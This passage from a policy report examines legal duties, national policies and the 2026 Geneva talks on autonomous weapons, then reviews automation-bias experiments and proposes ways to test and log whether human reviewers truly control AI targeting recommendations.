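If contracts allow any lawful use, the law has to carry more of the weight. The main text is the First Additional Protocol of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law. Article 57 is addressed to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must

- do everything feasible to verify that the target is military
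- choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm as low as feasible
- call off an attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated"
- cancel or suspend it if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive
- warn civilians in advance, unless circumstances do not permit.

If there is doubt whether a school or a house is serving a military purpose, attackers must presume that it isn't.

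What counts as "feasible" depends on the circumstances, including the time available. A staff with two days can do more than an officer with 7 seconds, so it has a duty to check much more, including old records like the one for the school at Minab. A force that creates its own time pressure has a weaker excuse than one under missile attack.

The rule on excessive harm doesn't specify how many civilian deaths a given military advantage can justify. Line 9 of the order above lets a zone commander approve a strike expected to kill up to five civilians, but even one death may be excessive if the target is a single empty launcher.

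If nobody can recall a weapon after launch, its commander can meet the duty to cancel only in advance, by limiting the area and time in which the weapon can operate. Article 36 adds an earlier check by requiring states to review whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Each state conducts its own review, and few publish the results.

### British, NATO and Chinese policy

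Other governments have chosen phrases about as elastic as the American one.

| | Key phrase | What it allows | Software that isn't a weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2023 | "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Autonomous weapons, after review | Outside the directive |
| United Kingdom, 2022 | "context-appropriate human involvement" | Weapons that select targets within limits people have set | Covered by a 2024 defence-wide rulebook for AI |
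| NATO, 2021 | "appropriate human-machine interaction" | Left to each member | Covered, in general terms |
| China, 2018 and 2022 | Weapons must remain under human control | Everything outside a narrow banned class | Not addressed in these papers |

Britain says it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any. Under its policy, however, a person can provide the necessary involvement by setting a weapon's limits in advance, so the commitment is narrower than it sounds. An American weapon that counts as autonomous under Directive 3000.09 might not count as fully autonomous under British policy. NATO's principles require that people be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways, but the alliance can't enforce these principles on its members.

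China has taken the strongest public position, supporting a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons since 2018. But its 2018 paper listed five features of such a weapon, including the "absence of human intervention and control during the entire process of executing a task" and having no way to stop it once it has started. A ban on weapons with these features would cover hardly any weapon that an army would want to buy, and it would not cover a drone that chose its own victims but could be switched off.

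### The Geneva decision of 21 November 2026

These differences carried over into the talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus. After five days of negotiation that ran into the early hours of Saturday 21 November, the parties "agreed to launch the elaboration of an international instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons over the next two years. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) quotes these words from the conference's president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thoni. The parties chose the word "elaborate" because some countries had objected to "negotiate".

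States at the UN arms conference did not decide whether the instrument on autonomous weapons will be binding, or which weapons to forbid and which only to regulate. Most states wanted a treaty. Stop Killer Robots called the resulting mandate "watered-down", and Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the weaker result to American and Russian opposition.

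The campaigners' disappointment is understandable, since any one of the 128 can still block the text at the end. A binding treaty without the United States and Russia would have had its own weakness, though other states have sometimes accepted that weakness. The 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, which states negotiated outside this convention, has more than 160 parties, but the United States, Russia and China are not among them.

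### Nuclear weapons

The Geneva talks cover only conventional weapons. Several states have made unusually direct promises about nuclear use, a strategic decision that belongs to heads of government.

| Who | Exact words |
|---|---|
| United States, Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | "maintain a human 'in the loop' for all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions "to initiate and terminate nuclear weapon employment" |
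| United Kingdom, Defence AI Strategy, 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" |
| France, the UK and the US, joint paper, 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" sovereign decisions "concerning nuclear weapons employment" |
| Presidents Biden and Xi, Lima, November 2024 | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
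| US Congress, defence act for 2025 | "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" |

Russia joined none of these statements.

The word "informing" in the 2022 wording matters because it would protect a role like that of Stanislav Petrov. He was the duty officer in September 1983 when a Soviet satellite system reported that American missiles were on their way, and he judged it a false alarm. He had no authority to launch anything, but his job was to inform the people who did. The Lima wording covers only the decision itself, so a state could keep that promise and still give its leader ten minutes to decide, based on an assessment that no person had checked.

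The American promise also has weaker backing than it did. In 2024 a White House framework barred agencies from using AI to remove the human described in the posture review. The June 2026 order rescinded the memorandum that the framework accompanied, along with the memorandum's "associated guidance". The new order's public text doesn't mention nuclear weapons, though a classified annex may. Congress's statement still stands, and the Senate's draft bill would make it a prohibition by barring AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". As Liang points out, the draft omits a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed eight days earlier.

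## Testing whether human control works

The Senate's draft ban on letting AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon, like most of the promises in the previous section, would work only if a person really made the decision. At a congressional hearing in September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, Anna Mysyshyn said that an approval button alone does not demonstrate control. According to Oliverio, she also doubted that one person supervising several AI systems could spot a wrong recommendation and step in before it did harm.

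The number of targets gives some reason to doubt that human control works. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine Operational Realities from Ukraine's Frontline* reports that Ukraine's Avengers software can pick out up to 12,000 enemy assets a week in drone and camera video, and that people still validate the targets. At that rate, one person at a time, checking around the clock, would have about 50 seconds per target.

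A person controls a decision only if five conditions hold, and an evaluator can test each of them.

| The person needs | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Enough time | Compare the time reviewers take with the time a careful check takes |
| Independent information | Show a wrong label and see whether any other source on the desk contradicts it |
| Training | Include cases in which the computer fails in ways that engineers already know about |
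| Authority to refuse | Have a senior officer press for approval of a bad target |
| A way to stop the action | Order a stop after approval and see whether the weapon obeys in time |

Human control fails if any one test fails, as when an officer has an hour to decide but no information except the computer's label. If a weapon fires by itself, the evaluator should apply the first four tests to whoever set its limits.

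### What experiments have found

Automation bias can lead a person to follow a computer's wrong advice (an error of commission) or to do nothing because the computer raised no alarm (an error of omission). Good automation can make both errors more likely. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) summarises research in which more automation improved routine work, but people monitoring it were slower to notice failures and needed time to work out what was happening before they could intervene. A 2016 review cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) found more bias with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied.

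The first large experiment on a military identification task, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024), tested 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries. In each of ten rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received advice said to come from an AI program or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 per cent for those with some, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. This fits the idea that a little knowledge makes people overconfident, but switching was not always a mistake, because much of the advice was right.

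In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Across the easier rounds with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time and the survey group 9.0 per cent. In rounds with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and views on AI.

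Army training may explain some of the gap, but the cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right. The public got 52 per cent, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. The adjustment should remove some of this effect, but another difference is that the public took the test in 2022, when fewer people had used AI tools.

The cadets and the public also appeared to reject correct advice about equally often, in 44 and 45 per cent of rounds, but those figures look inflated. Kahn and colleagues counted 1,592 rounds, close to the 1,560 expected if 702 people each had five easy rounds and received AI advice in four-ninths of them. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the advice matched the person's first answer, so anyone who kept a correct answer after correct advice would count as having rejected it.

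Advice had a much stronger effect in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). In its first experiment, 135 participants saw eight images flash by, each marked as enemy or ally. They then had to recall how one of the images was marked. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, after which they could change their answer and decide whether to fire a missile at the target. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent. Participants had little evidence to weigh against the robot's opinion, because they had seen the symbol for less than a second and never learned whether they had been right.

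In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) tested 36 active-duty American personnel trained to search sonar images of the seabed for threats. The operators worked through four sessions over about 24 hours without sleep. In three of the sessions, software circled possible targets, sometimes wrongly. While rested, the operators found 79.4 per cent of the main targets with the software and 78.7 per cent without it. They accepted about 27 per cent of the false cues and rejected about 22 per cent of the true ones.

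Neither rate clearly changed as the operators grew tired, but they became worse at judging which of their own answers were right. They also worked faster, taking 73 minutes in the last session, down from 103 at the start. The software did not measurably help rested operators. The experiment can't show whether it helped tired ones, because nobody worked through the night without it.

### How far the results apply to trained crews

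People often behave differently when the work is their own. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Several of the nine used online workers, who tend to hurry and had no stake in the tasks. The bias was much weaker when experts did a task that matched their real work.

Experience doesn't eliminate the tendency to follow a computer's wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes a test by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among the least experienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among the most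 experienced. A crew whose computer has been right in every exercise is in much the same position as those radiologists were after the first ten mammograms.

Some people distrust advice from computers. In *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, 57 computer science students disagreed more with advice on cyber threats when they thought it came from an AI. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that attitudes towards AI were a better predictor than demographic factors of how well people checked its suggestions, so an evaluator can't safely infer a crew's performance from its members' ages or backgrounds.

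Experiments on students help testers decide which errors to look for, but their percentages don't apply to a particular crew. Real operators know their equipment and can call another ship, which should help them, but they may also be exhausted, under fire and answerable to an impatient superior. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 were trained soldiers who trusted a label. Measuring a crew's error rate requires testing that crew on its own system.

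### Measures an evaluator can use

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | Time from opening a case to answering it, with the fastest tenth listed separately | A case may be open while the reviewer does something else |
| Refusal rate | Refusals divided by all recommendations | It depends on how often the computer is wrong |
| Errors caught | Wrong recommendations refused, divided by wrong ones shown | A reviewer who refuses everything scores 100% |
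| Good advice refused | Right recommendations refused, divided by right ones shown | A reviewer who approves everything gets a perfect 0% |
| Accuracy with and without the computer | Share of right answers from the crew alone, the computer alone and both together, on similar cases | Practice can raise whichever score comes last |

Richard and colleagues warn that if people approve nearly every recommendation, the system has in effect taken over the decision. Near-universal approval is a good reason to investigate, but a low refusal rate alone doesn't show whether reviewers are catching wrong recommendations. Suppose they refuse 10 of 1,000. If those ten were the only wrong ones, the reviewers made no mistakes, but if 100 were wrong, they missed at least 90. Ordering reviewers to refuse more would not help, because they could comply by refusing at random.

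The evaluator has to consider the errors operators catch together with the good advice they refuse. When rested, the sonar operators caught about 73 per cent of the false cues but also refused 22 per cent of the true ones.

The computer's accuracy on its own also matters. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* describes five earlier experiments in which people matched faces better with help from an algorithm that was more than 90.5 per cent accurate. But they still did worse than the algorithm alone, because they overturned correct answers and accepted wrong ones. In a military system, that result would mean the human reviewer was not improving identification. The reviewer might still be needed to judge whether an attack is lawful or worth the risk, which an accuracy score does not measure.

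### A test with planted errors

To measure how many errors a crew catches, an evaluator needs cases whose right answers are already certain. In a planted-error test, the evaluator takes old cases that analysts have verified independently, alters some of them, and mixes them into the queue of an ordinary shift. Reviewers know that such tests happen, but not when. Software must remove every planted case before it reaches a weapon. Airport scanners similarly add images of fake weapons to scans of real bags.

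A test with only a few planted errors gives a rough estimate of how often a reviewer catches them. If a reviewer catches 6 of 10, the measured rate is 60 per cent, but the 95 per cent interval runs from about 26 to 88 per cent. A reviewer whose true rate was 26 per cent would catch six or more about one time in 40, and one whose true rate was 88 per cent would catch six or fewer about as often. If the reviewer catches 60 of 100, the interval narrows to about 50 to 70 per cent. Small tests can also make a reviewer look too good, since catching all ten is compatible with a true rate of only 69 per cent.

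Comparing two versions of a display takes even more planted errors. If reviewers catch 60 per cent with one version and 70 per cent with the other, the evaluator needs about 360 errors for each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. These calculations treat each error as independent. If ten reviewers each get ten errors, one inattentive reviewer can lower the overall catch rate, so the real uncertainty is larger.

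Real errors may also be rare, and people search less thoroughly for things they seldom find. If one recommendation in 100 is wrong, a realistic test with 100 planted errors needs 10,000 cases. At 7.2 minutes each, that is ten days' work for the ten reviewers in the earlier targeting example. Planting five errors in every 100 cases cuts the test to two days, but reviewers who keep finding errors stay alert, so the test will probably overstate how many errors they would catch in real use.

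The evaluator should remove information as well as plant false information. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems look for them. The best system caught 71. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, made by deleting something from the paper. These rates come from programs and don't apply to officers, but officers may also miss omissions, because a clinic left off a no-strike list leaves nothing on the screen that looks wrong. Litvak did not measure false alarms, but a military test should, by including valid targets that look like mistakes.

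### Comparing the remedies

Displays can show where a recommendation came from and how old each piece of data is. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), an assistant that cited its sources raised reviewers' accuracy by 5.3 percentage points across 204 court cases and saved time. But court reviewers can open the cited document, while an officer may be unable to see the original radar data. Richard and colleagues caution that explanations sometimes make people rely more on a computer by making a wrong answer sound plausible. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also concludes from two studies that it is hard to help people judge an AI they know is usually right. Source and age are probably safer to display than a persuasive argument, since a reviewer can check them.

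As with two sensors, a second reviewer helps most if the two work independently. If each catches 60 per cent of errors, an independent pair catches 84 per cent. If half of each reviewer's misses have a shared cause, the pair catches 75 per cent. A second reviewer who sees the first one's answer may add much less. The pair will also stop more good recommendations. If each wrongly refuses 10 per cent of them and one refusal is enough, an independent pair stops 19 per cent. Litvak found 93 errors by pooling the answers of all the AI systems, but pooling AI answers is only an analogy for using two officers.

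Asking people to judge a case before they see the computer's advice may not stop them from deferring to it. Holbrook and colleagues had all their participants judge first, and most still changed their answers when the robot disagreed. The experiment had no comparison group that saw the advice straight away, so it can't show whether judging first helped a little. A more certain benefit of judging first is that it records the person's initial answer, so an evaluator can see whether the advice made the final decision better or worse.

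The evidence for slowing down high-risk approvals is indirect. Richard and colleagues report that the time people have is consistently among the strongest predictors of how well they take over from automation. A delay helps only if the reviewer uses it to check something. It also fails if the software classifies a dangerous case as low-risk, as it might have done with the school at Minab.

The times below assume the same staff of ten reviewers, who have 120 hours between them for 1,000 recommendations a day.

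| Remedy | Extra staff time a day | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Show sources and data age | 8 hours, at 30 seconds a case | A modest gain in court reviews |
| Second reviewer for every case | 120 hours, at 7.2 minutes a case | A gain that depends on independence |
| Judge before seeing the advice | 83 hours, at 5 minutes a case | A better record, but weak protection |
| One hour each for the 50 riskiest cases | 44 hours | Probably a gain, if the sorting is right |

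Showing sources takes the least extra work and should come first. A staff could then give each of the 50 riskiest cases a full hour and a second reviewer, which would take about 94 extra hours in total. None of these measures suits a ship with 7 seconds to decide. Its crew has to do its checking earlier, when it sets the conditions for automatic fire.

In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) recommend training, better procedures and better design. Instructors can start by running exercises in which the computer makes mistakes, instead of relying on the routine drills that Hawley criticised in Patriot training.

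### Heavy load and lost links

A reviewer who catches most errors on a quiet day may miss them when recommendations pile up, and reviewers have the least time to intervene when the fighting is heaviest. A test of the whole network should therefore repeat the planted errors at several workloads. An evaluator might give each reviewer 10, 30 and 60 recommendations an hour, with the links working, slow or cut. Planting 100 errors in each of these nine combinations would take 900 errors, so it makes sense to start with the hardest combinations. If the share of errors caught drops sharply somewhere between 30 and 60 recommendations an hour, the commander has a measured limit, above which the software should hold back low-priority recommendations instead of shortening every review.

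The evaluator should also cut the link at awkward moments, such as just after an officer approves a strike, or between a stop order and the weapon's reply. The weapon should follow its rule for lost contact, and the screen should mark frozen tracks as old. When the link returns, the staff should be able to see what the weapon did while it was down. Even if a stop order works in all 30 trials, the true failure rate could be about 10 per cent. It takes about 300 trials without a failure to show that the rate is probably below 1 per cent.

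AI agents, which choose their own tools and carry out tasks in several steps, make such tests harder. Richard and colleagues describe separate agents that plan supply, strikes and reconnaissance. Each plan may be sound on its own, but the plans may put the same forces in different places, and testers would find the conflict only by running the agents together. Testers also have to repeat each test because results can vary between runs. An agent that keeps a memory may behave differently a month later even if nobody has updated it. Richard and colleagues therefore want test evidence to have expiry conditions and the remaining risk to have a named owner.

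A review of 240 documented testing practices did not assess how well people can supervise agents, because that requires experiments on people. The DASH wargames put people and software together, but the published results mostly cover speed and the quality of plans. An exercise that combined planted errors, heavy load and failing links would test control more directly.

### Records for reconstructing a decision

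After a bad strike, investigators need to know what the crew could have known at the time. The system should automatically save

- the recommendation exactly as it appeared on the screen, with any warnings beside it
- the data behind it, with the source and age of each item
- the software version and settings, and which sensors and links were working
- when the reviewer opened the case, what the reviewer looked at, and any first answer
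- the decision, the reason for it, and the authority under which the person made it
- any stop order, with the time it was sent and the time the weapon received it.

All the clocks used to timestamp the log have to agree, because a two-second error could make a stop order seem to come before a launch when it came after. Someone outside the unit should hold a copy of the log that the unit cannot change.

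Records need to include the original data as well as the software, because a second run without those data may give a different answer from the one the officer saw. Joseph Chapa told the September hearing that small changes in the input can greatly change what a statistical AI system produces, and that it can be hard to work out afterwards how a complex system reached a recommendation.

People's reasoning is harder to record. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) proposes "narrative audits" that turn a commander's reasoning into an accountable record. A theatre staff has time to write a few sentences for each target, but a ship's crew under attack does not, so its members should record a spoken account soon afterwards, preferably before they learn what they hit. Even then, memory is a poor substitute for data, as the tapes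 from the *Vincennes* showed.

A drone that explodes on its target destroys any log it carries. If its link has already failed, its pre-launch settings may be the only evidence of what its commander authorised, so the unit has to save them before takeoff.
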